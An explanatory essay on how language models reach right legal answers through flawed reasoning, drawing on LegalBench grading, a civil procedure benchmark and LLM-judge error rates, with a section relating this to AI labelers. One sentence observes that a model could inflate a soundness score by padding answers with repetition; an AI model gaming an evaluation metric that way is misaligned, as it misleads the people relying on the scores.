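# Right legal answers from wrong reasoning: what tests of language models show, and what they mean for AI labelers

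## How a legal answer can be right while its reasoning is wrong

A large language model usually answers a legal question with a verdict, which is the final answer ("no jurisdiction", "option D"), and a rationale, which is its written reasons for that verdict. Many tests of legal ability check only whether the verdict matches a gold answer, the answer that the test's makers fixed in advance. Some researchers also grade the rationale, because a model can reach the right verdict after stating the law wrongly or skipping the point that decides the case.

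Suppose a shop must refund any buyer who (1) returns the goods within 30 days and (2) shows a receipt. A buyer who bought a kettle on March 1 brings it back on April 10 without a receipt. The shop owes no refund, both because 40 days have passed and because there is no receipt. A model answers that the return was in time but that no refund is due because the buyer has no receipt. The model misapplied the time limit, and its verdict is right only because the receipt was missing. If the next buyer has the same dates and a receipt, the same miscount produces a refund that the shop does not owe.

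When a legal rule requires two conditions, a model can misjudge one and still reach the right answer. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four possible fact patterns, and the model can misjudge either condition in each pattern, which gives eight possible single mistakes. Four of the eight leave the answer unchanged. For example, misjudging one condition doesn't change the answer when both fail, though it does when both hold. With three required conditions, 18 of the 24 possible single mistakes leave the answer unchanged. Real cases aren't spread evenly over these patterns, so the fractions don't predict how often a model will reach the right answer despite an error. They do show that a correct "no" is weak evidence that the model judged every condition correctly.

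### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American lawyers commonly divide legal reasoning into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion, or IRAC. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models, illustrates these steps with a fictional company called BusinessMart. The company sells most of its goods in Texas, runs a factory in Florida and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. Someone sues it in federal court, and the court must decide where its "principal place of business" is.

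That question is the issue. The rule comes from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which held that a corporation's principal place of business is where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The application connects the facts to the rule's conditions. Here, the chief executive and the board are high-level officers, and they run the company from California. The conclusion is that the company's principal place of business is in California.

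A model could also answer California by using a cruder rule, such as that a company's principal place of business is wherever it has registered a head office. The BusinessMart question would never expose this mistake, which would show up in a question about a company with a nominal head office in one state and its executives in another.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) says the demanding part of IRAC is the middle, where one selects the correct rule and applies it to the facts. It also notes that IRAC has no step for establishing the facts and weighing the evidence. This omission matters for language models because they can invent a fact as easily as they can misstate a rule.

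IRAC also doesn't guarantee that a question has one right answer. Guha and colleagues restrict their tasks to questions with objectively correct answers, and acknowledge that reasonable people may differ over the conclusion when facts are unclear or contested. It therefore makes most sense to call a verdict right in clear cases, since in contested ones there may be little to grade besides the quality of the argument.

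### Why the reasons count as part of the answer

Under the State Bar of California's *Exam Content Instructions by Question Type*, an essay that contains only conclusions earns "little or no credit", and candidates must show that they can use legal principles as well as remember them. The Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Essay Answers* has almost the same warning. But exams exist to test skill, so we would expect examiners to ask for the reasoning. Courts provide better evidence because their decisions determine who wins or loses.

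In the 1940s the U.S. Supreme Court twice reviewed the same outcome in a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the managers of a utility holding company. The managers had bought preferred stock while the company's reorganization was before the Commission. The Commission refused to let them convert that stock into shares of the new company, as other holders could, and made them surrender it at cost plus accumulated dividends. It based the order on principles it believed courts had already established. Courts had established no such principles, so the Supreme Court set the order aside. The Commission then reconsidered and reached the same result, but based it instead on the standards of the governing statute and its own experience with reorganizations. The Court upheld the second order, though only the reasoning had changed.

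Canadian law treats administrative decisions similarly. The majority in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) wrote that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable." Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker's own reasons must justify the outcome. If those reasons have a fundamental gap, a reviewing court should not ordinarily write better ones. But the majority also said that written reasons need not be perfect, and that omitting an argument or detail does not by itself invalidate a decision. Anyone who grades a model's rationale must likewise decide which errors count. A grader who counts every error will report more flawed answers than one who counts only the errors that the conclusion depends on.

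A US appeals court can uphold a trial court's judgment even if the trial judge reached it by bad reasoning. *Right for Any Reason* (Anderson, 2023) traces this practice to the early nineteenth century. One justification is that sending a case back is wasteful if only one outcome is possible. Another is that appeals courts review judgments, not the opinions that explain them. Georgia's supreme court defended the idea in 1879 with a verse by Oliver Goldsmith about a tipsy coachman whose chariot still gets home, and Florida's courts still call it the "tipsy coachman" rule.

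Appellate practice seems less of an exception to the law's concern with reasons than it first appears. The appeals court goes through the record itself and finds a sound ground for the same judgment instead of relying on the faulty reasoning, so a second, more careful reasoner supports the result. A person who reads a model's answer and cannot check it independently has no such support. Reasons also affect later cases. Sherwin, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, notes that modern judges openly admit to creating law for future cases as they explain their decisions. In the kettle example, too, the miscounted days did no harm until the next buyer turned up with a receipt.

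### Four combinations, and several kinds of flaw

An answer and the reasoning behind it can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table shows all four for the kettle case, where the right answer is "no refund".

| Verdict | Rationale | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Forty days is too late, and there is no receipt. No refund. |
| Right | Flawed | The return was in time, but there is no receipt. No refund. |
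| Wrong | Flawed | The return was in time, and the buyer showed a receipt. Refund due. |
| Wrong | Sound until the last line | Forty days is too late, and there is no receipt. Refund due. |

A test that grades only verdicts gives the top two rows the same mark. The bottom row can arise when a model reasons properly but then states the wrong outcome, or when the gold answer is itself mistaken. Some grading schemes rule this row out by definition. Guha and colleagues count a wrong legal outcome as an error in the explanation, so an explanation that asserts one can't be marked correct.

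Another example from Guha and colleagues helps separate the kinds of flawed reasoning. Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a body of American commercial law, governs sales of goods, meaning movable, tangible things, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The UCC therefore governs this sale, but a model can reach that answer while making any of three errors. It misstates the rule if it says that "the UCC governs all contracts under $100." It misapplies the rule if it quotes it correctly but reasons that the bike is a good because Alice owns it, since ownership is not part of the definition. It invents a fact if it adds that Alice runs a bicycle shop.

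*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark built on legal practice tasks, distinguishes two kinds of misstatement of law: citing the correct provision but getting its content wrong, and getting the content right but citing the wrong provision. A lawyer could quickly fix a wrong citation, but wrong content under a correct citation is worse because the citation makes the statement look checked.

An explanation can also be conclusory, meaning that it restates the rule, the facts and the outcome without showing how the facts meet the rule. In the bike case, the model writes that Alice is selling Bob her bike, that the UCC governs sales of goods, and that the UCC therefore governs. Each statement is true, but the explanation omits the inference that a bike is a good. Guha and colleagues score explanations separately for correctness (no errors) and analysis (the inferences are there). Their five types of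 error are misstated rules, misstated facts, wrong outcomes, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. A conclusory explanation contains none of these, so it passes on correctness but fails on analysis.

A model may argue at length without addressing the issue that decides the case, which is a different failure from giving a conclusory rationale. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean lawsuit in which the beneficiary of an insurance policy demands payment after a death. To win, the beneficiary must show that the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external, and the court dismisses the claim. Two answers may both predict dismissal even though only one examines whether the cause was external or an existing medical condition. The paper argues that legal experts would find that answer more useful.

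They call it a decomposition error when a model fails to identify a relevant sub-issue, and a deduction error when it identifies the sub-issue but reasons wrongly about the facts. In this case, OpenAI's o3 made a deduction error because a paramedic's report misled it into attributing the death to choking. EXAONE-3.5 made a decomposition error because it never broke the question of coverage into its parts.

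Lawyers can largely agree on such labels. Lee and colleagues had two independent groups of licensed Korean lawyers mark answers to 44 problems, issue by issue. Agreement between the groups reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually ask for more than 0.67. But the lawyers worked from a list of issues drawn from the court's own judgment, which removes much of the room for dispute, so graders without such a list would probably agree less.

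### The flawed share, and the part played by luck

To compare studies, one needs a single number for how often a right verdict comes with a bad rationale. Call an answer error-free if its verdict is right and the grader found no error in its rationale. The flawed share is then the fraction of right verdicts that are not error-free:

$$\text{flawed share} = 1 - \frac{\text{error-free answers}}{\text{right verdicts}}$$

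Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 verdicts right, and gives an error-free rationale for 60 of those 80. Its flawed share is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. The denominator is the 80 right verdicts, not all 100 questions, because the aim is to learn how reliably a right verdict indicates sound reasoning. The flawed share also depends on what the grader counts as an error. If 20 of the 60 error-free rationales are conclusory, and a stricter grader rejects those too, the flawed share doubles to 50% for the same output.

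Some right verdicts are plain luck, and luck is more common when there are few verdicts to choose from. Take a model that knows the rule in 60 of 100 cases and answers those correctly, and that guesses in the other 40. With two options, it guesses right 20 times, so it has 80 right verdicts, of which 20 (25%) are luck. With four options it guesses right only 10 times, and luck accounts for 10 of 70 right verdicts, or 14%. With ten options the figure drops to about 6%. In general, if the model knows the rule in a fraction $p$ of cases and chooses among $k$ options otherwise, then

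$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{(1-p)/k}{p + (1-p)/k}$$

Some tests mostly offer two options, as LegalBench does in 112 of its 162 tasks. The share of right verdicts that come from luck depends as much on the model's knowledge as on the number of options. If a model knows the rule in 90% of cases and guesses in the rest, only about 5% of its right verdicts come from luck, even with two options.

This toy model assumes that guesses are random, but real ones surely aren't. A language model that doesn't know the rule may rely on the wording of the question or choose the more common outcome. If "no" is the right answer in 80% of the 40 cases it doesn't understand, and it always says "no" to those, it gets 32 right and the lucky share rises to about 35%. Cleverly written wrong options would lower the share. The calculation also assumes that a model that knows the rule applies it soundly, but the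 kettle case shows that a model can apply a rule badly and still reach the right verdict. The lucky share therefore illustrates one route to a flawed answer and can't replace a measurement of the flawed share.

### AI labelers

An AI labeler is a model that compares responses under written principles to produce training data for another model. The principles developers use to train an assistant's behavior are called its constitution. The labeler's task resembles applying a legal rule to facts. A principle such as "prefer the less harmful response" is the rule, the conversation and candidate responses are the facts, and "response A is better" is the verdict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares drafting the principles to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and the training that follows to enforcement. The comparison is imperfect because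 it is much easier to check whether someone met a 30-day deadline than whether a response is less harmful. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution's principles are vague and cannot supply their own interpretation, and *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) warns that different models can produce different labels from the same constitution. More precise drafting seems to help. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), detailed definitions combined with panels of models cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, and most of the remaining disputes involved ambiguous cases to which more than one provision applied. Even when a principle is clear, a labeler usually has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can misread the principle and still pick the right response.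 Researchers have begun to measure this.

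## LegalBench's rule-application tasks, graded by hand

Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) wrote 44 short legal tasks as an early, smaller version of LegalBench. On some of them, they scored separately whether a model's verdict was right and whether its explanation was legally coherent. In one task, the model had to decide whether a court had authority over a defendant. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0.79 for its verdicts on that task and 0.40 for its explanations. Explanations almost always scored well below verdicts, even on tasks where the verdicts were good.

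The full benchmark followed in 2023. It tested stronger models and included a written guide for grading their explanations. Its scores allow only a rough estimate of how often the reasoning was flawed.

### The same twelve tasks, used twice

Twelve of LegalBench's tasks produce two sets of scores. Six of them concern diversity jurisdiction, which lets US federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. The other six ask:

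- whether a piece of evidence is hearsay
- whether a court has personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over a particular defendant
- how distinctive a trademark is
- whether a telemarketer broke a federal sales rule
- on what grounds a company that buys another's assets might also take on its liabilities
- whether the UCC or the common law governs a contract

In the first use, which Guha and colleagues call "rule-conclusion", the model gives only an outcome, which is scored against the gold answer. In the second, "rule-application", the prompt also tells the model to explain its reasoning, and a person with legal training reads each explanation. Guha and colleagues tested 20 models on outcomes but only three on explanations (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1), because smaller models of the time mostly couldn't write out legal reasoning.

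The prompt states the rule in both uses, so a model doesn't need to remember any law, and if it misstates the rule, it contradicts the prompt. Legal work is usually harder. In a separate LegalBench task, the same models had to recall rules from basic law school courses, and a grader accepted 72% of GPT-4's answers, 46% of GPT-3.5's and 77% of Claude-1's. On a question that doesn't supply the rule, mistakes in recalling it would add to mistakes in applying it.

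The cases are also easy. Guha and colleagues say that first-year law students should do the diversity tasks perfectly, and they wrote the trademark examples so that each has a definite answer. This makes the errors easier to interpret, since few can be reasonable disagreements about unsettled law.

### Two marks and an answer guide

The grader gives each explanation two marks. The first, for correctness, requires every step to be free of errors in the rule, facts, outcome, logic or arithmetic. For example, an explanation fails if it treats a boat rental as a contract for a service, because a boat is a movable, tangible thing. It also fails if it adds a fact that isn't in the case.

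An explanation earns the second mark, analysis, only if it gives the inferences that lead from the facts to the outcome. Guha and colleagues added this mark after noticing that models often restated the rule without mentioning the facts. An explanation that fails on correctness automatically fails on analysis, so the analysis score can never exceed the correctness score. The analysis score is the percentage of explanations that contain no errors and show how the facts lead to the outcome.

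For each task, an answer guide lists the inferences that every case requires and describes common mistakes. In the sale of Alice's bike to Bob, the required inference is that a bike is a good. Guha and colleagues use this case to show how the marks work:

| What the explanation gives as its reason | Correctness | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The common law governs, because it governs all goods | Fail | Fail |
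| The UCC governs, because it governs sales of goods | Pass | Fail |
| The UCC governs, because a bike is a good and the UCC governs all goods | Pass | Pass |

The first explanation gets the outcome wrong as well as the rule, so it doesn't count toward the flawed share.

A guide helps a grader mark similar answers alike, but it doesn't show whether another lawyer would give the same marks. Guha and colleagues describe a single law-trained grader for these tasks. They give no figure for agreement between graders, unlike Lee and colleagues, who had two groups of Korean lawyers mark the same answers.

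### Scores for three models from 2023

The table gives each model's average over the twelve tasks, with every task counting equally. The last two columns are calculations from those averages.

| Model | Right verdict | Error-free explanation | Error-free, with analysis | Flawed share | Flawed share if conclusory explanations also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 9% | 11% |
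| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 25% | 43% |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 | 23% | 26% |

By this estimate, about one in four of GPT-3.5's right verdicts (1 − 58.5/78.0, or 25%) came with an explanation that contained an error. For GPT-4, it was about one in eleven. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 look almost the same on verdicts and errors, but they differ in how often their explanations included the reasoning. On the UCC task, GPT-3.5 got every verdict right and its explanations had no errors, yet only 47.8% of them contained the necessary inference. On personal jurisdiction, 68% of its explanations were error-free, but only 10% also contained analysis. Counting conclusory explanations as flawed therefore raises GPT-3.5's flawed share by 18 percentage points and Claude-1's by only 3.

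GPT-4 seldom gave conclusions without analysis except on hearsay, where 75.5% of its explanations were error-free but only 47.9% were error-free and contained analysis. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. In one case, the dispute is over whether Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car, and the evidence is Kelly's statement that a witness told her Henry was on his phone while driving. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay, explaining that the witness spoke outside court and that the statement was meant to prove Henry was on his phone. The grader found no error but withheld the analysis mark because GPT-4 never explained how being on the phone bears on whether Henry drove negligently. A more lenient lawyer might have given the mark, since the connection is obvious. The stricter flawed share, which counts explanations without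 analysis as flawed, depends on many such judgments.

### Sophia's lawsuit and David's bicycle shop

A federal court has diversity jurisdiction if no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant (complete diversity) and more than $75,000 is at stake. A plaintiff can add together several claims against one defendant to pass $75,000, but can't add together claims against different defendants. Two plaintiffs can't combine their claims.

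In one of the simplest cases, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for legal malpractice and asks for $34,000. There is no jurisdiction because the amount is too small. GPT-3.5 reached that verdict and gave the amount as a reason, but it also wrote that the two women "are not diverse because Sophia and Ava are both from different states". This reverses the rule, under which being from different states makes them diverse. As in the kettle example, the verdict was right only because another condition failed. If Sophia had asked for $340,000, the same mistake would have led to the wrong answer.

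GPT-3.5 probably didn't have the rule backwards in any consistent way. When it gave only verdicts on these one-plaintiff, one-defendant cases, it scored 88.4% on a scale that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally. A model that always reversed the diversity condition would get every "yes" case wrong and couldn't score above 50%. So the sentence about Sophia and Ava was more likely an occasional lapse than a sign of the rule behind GPT-3.5's verdicts. It is still a false statement of law, and a reader who relied on it would learn the rule backwards.

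Claude-1's error in another case involves an invented fact. Ana, a lawyer who lives in Texas, buys a bicycle in Louisiana from David, who runs a bike shop there. She rides it home, and just after she crosses into Texas the seat explodes and injures her. She sues David in Louisiana. Under LegalBench's simplified rule, a court has personal jurisdiction if the defendant is domiciled in the state (which here means living there), or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises from those contacts.

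Claude-1 correctly answered that the Louisiana court has jurisdiction. It first stated that David is domiciled in Louisiana, which isn't in the facts. It then argued that David does business in Louisiana and that Ana's claim arises from the sale there. That second argument is enough to establish jurisdiction without the invented domicile. The grader still failed the explanation, as the guidelines require.

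David's case shows that a correct "yes" can also hide an error when a rule can be satisfied in more than one way. The invented domicile would matter if David lived in Mississippi, commuted to the shop, and were sued in Louisiana over a car crash in Florida. The claim would then be unrelated to the shop, so only domicile could give the Louisiana court jurisdiction.

### Errors of very different weight

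Models also sometimes got the arithmetic wrong in the diversity tasks, calling $50,000 more than $75,000. In the telemarketing task, they sometimes cited the wrong part of the rule. For example, a model might correctly say that a seller failed to disclose something but cite the part on misrepresentation instead of the part on required disclosures. *PLawBench* treats correct content under a wrong citation as a separate kind of error, but LegalBench's correctness mark counts a wrong citation the same as a reversed rule. The flawed share therefore includes both errors that a lawyer could fix in seconds and errors that would mislead a client.

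Longer problems give a model more chances to make an error. The hardest diversity task has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant, so a full explanation has to compare four pairs of home states and calculate two sums. If a model gets each of these six steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, 53% of its explanations will be error-free. Many of the mistakes won't change its yes-or-no verdict. GPT-3.5 scored 77.3 for its verdicts on this task, but only 2 of its 30 explanations (6.7%) were error-free. GPT-4 scored 90.5 for its verdicts, and 80% of its explanations were error-free.

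Well-chosen cases can also expose bad reasoning without anyone reading a model's explanations. Guha and colleagues divided the hearsay cases into groups that each test a different part of the rule. GPT-3.5 got 97% right in the ordinary group, where a party uses a statement made outside court to prove that what it says is true. In another group, a party introduces the statement for a different purpose. For example, if the question is whether Alex is a soccer fan, Alex's remark that Real Madrid is the greatest team in the world isn't hearsay, because nobody is trying to prove that Real Madrid is the greatest. GPT-3.5 got only 25% of these right, and GPT-4 got 45%. A model that calls almost any remark made outside court hearsay would produce roughly this pattern. The groups contain between 12 and 29 cases, so the percentages are imprecise, but GPT-3.5's 72-point drop is unlikely to be due to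 chance. The method requires the test's makers to guess in advance which shortcut a model will take.

### Why the flawed shares are only rough

The calculation is inexact because the verdicts and the explanations came from separate prompts. A model may reach a different verdict when it has to explain its reasoning, and Guha and colleagues don't give the percentage of right verdicts among the answers with explanations.

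The 2022 trial suggests that this could matter. In that trial, Guha and colleagues also used chain-of-thought prompts, which encourage a model to write out its reasoning before answering. With these prompts, GPT-3's verdict score on personal jurisdiction rose from 0.58 to 0.79, and scores rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of tasks). If explaining also improved verdicts in 2023, the answers with explanations included more right verdicts than the table shows, and the true flawed shares were higher.

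But the effect may have been smaller in 2023. In four of the five sample explanations that Guha and colleagues discuss in detail, the verdict comes before the reasons, and the fifth contains no reasons. Reasons written after a verdict can't have improved it, and they are better read as justifications of the verdict than as records of how the model reached it.

We can set limits on the flawed share without knowing the missing percentage. The grader fails any explanation with a wrong outcome, so every error-free explanation comes with a right verdict. For GPT-4, then, between 82.2% and 100% of the verdicts in the explained answers were right. The flawed share is therefore between zero, if 82.2% were right, and about 18%, if all were. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about 42% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for Claude-1.

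The two scores are also calculated differently. The explanation score is a plain percentage, while most verdict scores use balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on each possible answer. For example, if the right answer is "no" in 80 cases and "yes" in 20, a model that gets 76 of the "no" cases and 10 of the "yes" cases right has a plain accuracy of 86%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 95% and 50%, or 72.5%. Dividing the explanation score by a balanced verdict score can therefore give a misleading result.

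The task-by-task scores show that this is a real problem. If both scores came from the same answers and used the same scale, a model could never have more error-free explanations than right verdicts. Yet the explanation score is higher in 5 of the 36 combinations of model and task. For instance, GPT-4 scored 91.4 for its verdicts on personal jurisdiction and 94.0 for its explanations.

The mismatch is worst in the task about buying another company's assets, where a case can have several right answers. Verdicts are graded with an F1 score, which gives partial credit. A model that names only one of two applicable grounds gets an F1 of 0.67, but a grader may well fail its explanation as incomplete. GPT-4 scored 57.1 for verdicts on this task and 19.1 for explanations. Leaving out this task, because its two scores aren't comparable, lowers the flawed share from 9% to 5% for GPT-4, from 25% to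 22% for GPT-3.5 and from 23% to 21% for Claude-1.

The trademark task allows a cleaner comparison. It has five possible answers with nearly equal numbers of cases, so balanced and plain accuracy are almost the same, and the grader read all 95 explanations. The scores correspond to these counts:

| Model | Right verdicts out of 95 | Error-free explanations out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 80 |
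| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 46 |
| Claude-1 | 63 | 62 |

Here the flawed share is between 1% and 2% for GPT-4 and Claude-1, and 23% for GPT-3.5. The low numbers make sense because explaining why a name belongs in a category mostly means saying how it relates to the product, and a model that gets this wrong will usually choose the wrong category too. For example, Claude-1 wrote that the name "Trim" for nail clippers only hints at what the product does. The name describes it directly, so both the explanation and the chosen category were wrong. In the diversity tasks, by contrast, a model can get one condition wrong and still answer correctly.

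Finally, the grader read only 30 explanations from each diversity task, so each one moves a task's score by 3.3 points. In the task with two plaintiffs, one defendant and one claim each, Claude-1 scored 97.9 for verdicts, and 13 of its 30 explanations were error-free. That gives a flawed share of 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 74%. The averages over all twelve tasks are much steadier. Sampling in the diversity tasks adds only two or three points of uncertainty to each model's average explanation score, so the separate prompts and the different scales are bigger problems.

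There is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 often gave faulty explanations for right verdicts, since the pattern appears in the trademark task as well as in the averages. The Claude-1 result depends heavily on the diversity tasks. For GPT-4, 9% is a plausible share of flawed explanations, but so is 3% or 15%.

### Later uses of LegalBench

A search of work published since 2025 found no study that repeated the hand-grading of explanations with newer models. Researchers still use LegalBench, but mostly for its verdicts. For example, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses 21,167 test cases from 15 of its tasks and leaves the field for explanations empty, because the dataset supplies final answers without step-by-step reasoning.

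The closest recent work involving experts tests a machine grader. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, includes LeMAJ, an LLM judge that splits an answer into separate legal points and assesses them. On LegalBench answers, LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with those of legal experts, out of a maximum of 1. On its developers' own data, the correlation was only 0.26. These figures measure how well a machine grades, not how often a current model reaches the right verdict with faulty reasons.

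A rerun would be fairly simple because Guha and colleagues released their prompts and answer guides. It should take the verdict and the explanation from the same answer and score both on the same scale, which would remove the two largest sources of uncertainty. It would probably also need new cases, because Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some of their tasks might have been in the models' training data, and the material has now been public for three years.

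## Civil procedure questions and the errors behind right answers

LegalBench's flawed shares are rough mainly because the verdicts and the explanations came from separate prompts. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, graded the verdict and the reasoning in the same answer. They gave five language models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, the rules for conducting a lawsuit, and told each to write numbered steps before choosing an option. By their scores, about 40% of GPT-4o's right verdicts followed reasoning that contained an error. But GPT-4o itself did the grading, and people who graded a sample of answers from the other four models found far fewer errors behind right verdicts.

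The questions come from Joseph Glannon's study guide for law students, which Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022) turned into a dataset with Glannon's permission in *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*. Each question has three to five options, one of them correct, and the book explains why each option succeeds or fails. As in LegalBench's rule-application tasks, a model didn't have to remember any law, because Mishra and colleagues included the book's introduction to the relevant law in the prompt. But the questions are harder than LegalBench's, and some of the wrong options are traps for students who half understand the rule.

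### Right conclusions from false premises

In the error scheme, every step before the final answer is a premise and the final answer is the conclusion. A premise can go wrong in three ways:

- misinterpretation, where the model misunderstands or misapplies a rule, overlooks part of the text, or assumes something that the text doesn't support
- factual hallucination, where the model contradicts the facts of the case or makes some up
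- irrelevant premise, where the step doesn't help to answer the question, even if it is true

The label "right conclusion from false premises" applies when a model picks the correct option after at least one faulty premise. Other labels cover right conclusions from incomplete premises and wrong conclusions from false or incomplete premises.

One example concerns removal, the moving of a case from state court to federal court. Castor Chemical, a California company, sues Pollux, a Californian, in state court for breaking a contract to make a drug. Pollux answers that federal patent law forbade making the drug, and removes the case. The removal is improper because a case arises under federal law only if the plaintiff's own claim relies on federal law, and Castor's contract claim relies on state law.

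One model chose the correct option but reasoned that Pollux couldn't remove the case because Castor had filed it in a state court. Every removed case starts in a state court, so this reasoning would rule out all removal. The human annotator also marked a factual hallucination because the model had called both parties companies, when Pollux is a person. The scheme counts this error even though it could hardly have affected the answer.

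Mishra and colleagues report three scores. Soundness is the number of error-free steps divided by the total number of steps, averaged over a model's answers. Accuracy is the share of answers with the right verdict. Correctness is the share in which the verdict and every step are right, so it counts error-free answers. One minus correctness divided by accuracy gives the flawed share:

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Flawed share |
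|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 | 40% |

GPT-4o answered 129 of the 175 questions correctly. Of those answers, 78 were error-free and 51 (about 40%) contained errors.

The paper emphasizes the drop from accuracy to correctness, which averages 27 percentage points. Looking only at that drop, we can miss how little we learn from a weak model's right verdict. The drop is smaller for Mistral-7B (24 points) than for GPT-4o (29 points), but Mistral-7B reached far fewer right verdicts, and about two thirds of them came with an error.

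GPT-4o's soundness is much higher than its correctness because one bad step makes the whole answer count as incorrect. Its answers averaged 5.56 steps. If errors were spread at random over those steps, only about 26% of answers would contain none (0.784 to the power 5.56). The actual figure is 45%, so errors cluster in certain answers. Mishra and colleagues observe that many steps repeat the question or the law, and that most errors occur in the smaller number of steps that infer something new. A model could therefore raise its soundness score by padding its answers with repetition.

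For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the most common error in the conclusion was "right conclusion from false premises". For the three weaker models, it was "wrong conclusion from false premises". The difference arises partly because the stronger models reached fewer wrong verdicts. GPT-4o gave only 46 in total, so its 51 flawed right answers were bound to outnumber them. The human grading doesn't show the same pattern.

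### Thirty questions graded by people

Four students, two of them undergraduates and two graduates, graded the answers of every model except GPT-4o to 30 of the questions. The paper doesn't describe them as law students, but they could consult the book's explanations. An answer took 30 to 60 minutes, which is why Mishra and colleagues built an LLM judge for the full set. The scores for the 30 questions correspond to these counts:

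| Model | Right verdicts out of 30 | Error-free answers out of 30 | Flawed share, human graders | Flawed share, LLM judge on all 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 4 | 50% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13 | 8 | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 7 | 30% | 48% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 18 | 15 | 17% | 42% |

The human figure is lower than the judge's for all four models. For GPT-4-turbo, human graders found flaws in 3 of 18 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 41%, just below the judge's 42%. An easier sample can't readily explain the gap, because all four models were less accurate on these 30 questions than on the full set.

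The human results aren't fully consistent, either. A separate count of error types in the same paper lists 16 error-free answers from GPT-4-turbo and one right conclusion from false premises, which would mean that 6% of its right answers had flawed reasoning. The count also lists 11 wrong conclusions from false premises, so in the human grading, GPT-4-turbo's faulty steps nearly always came with a wrong conclusion.

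The graders could also be wrong. In the Castor case, the annotator's correction says that the plaintiff relied on a state-law tort, but breach of contract isn't a tort. Three of the students agreed closely when they independently graded ten of Mistral-7B's answers (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). A civil procedure teacher might still have disagreed with them, though the book's explanations probably kept them from making serious mistakes.

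Of the roughly 130 errors found in individual steps, 115 were misinterpretations and only eight were factual hallucinations. The difference is partly due to the breadth of the misinterpretation category, but it also suggests that these models rarely invented facts when the prompt contained all the necessary information.

### How false alarms accumulate

The LLM judge runs several prompts on GPT-4o. One checks for any error, and two others check for misinterpretations and irrelevant premises. To find hallucinations, the judge writes questions about each step and answers them from the text of the problem. Another prompt merges the findings, and the last one labels the conclusion. The judge's input includes the book's explanation as well as the model's answer.

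Mishra and colleagues compared the judge's results with the human grading, step by step. The judge caught 84% to 91% of the steps that people had marked as faulty, depending on the model. It recognized 86% to 94% of the error-free steps and wrongly flagged the other 6% to 14%.

Those rates look good until one considers that an answer must get through every step without a flag. If the judge recognizes an error-free step with probability $r$, and its mistakes are independent, then in a sound answer of $n$ steps

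$$\text{chance of at least one false alarm} = 1 - r^{\,n}$$

GPT-4-turbo's answers averaged 4.63 steps. The judge would wrongly flag 25% of sound answers of that length with $r$ at 0.94, and 50% with $r$ at 0.86. At GPT-4o's average of 5.56 steps, the same values of $r$ give 30% and 56%. A model that writes longer explanations will therefore tend to have a higher share of its answers flagged, even if its reasoning is no worse.

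The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. The judge recognized 87% of the error-free steps in GPT-4-turbo's own answers, so the formula predicts that it would flag 48% of sound answers. On the full set it flagged only 42% of right answers, and some of those presumably did contain errors. False alarms must therefore cluster, which would happen if a judge that misunderstands a question flags several steps of the same answer.

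The paper also compares whole answers, which avoids the assumption. People found 16 of GPT-4-turbo's answers error-free, and the judge agreed on 12 of them. Across all four models, the judge agreed on 28 of 36, so it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound answers.

At that false-alarm rate, the judge would flag 42% of the answers if about 23% were really flawed, because it would flag those plus a quarter of the other 77%. If it also misses some flawed answers, the true share is a little higher (28% if it catches 87% of them). Both estimates fall between the students' figure and the judge's. But the false-alarm rate is based on 4 answers out of 16, and its 95% interval runs from 7% to 52%, which puts GPT-4-turbo's flawed share anywhere from zero to 38%.

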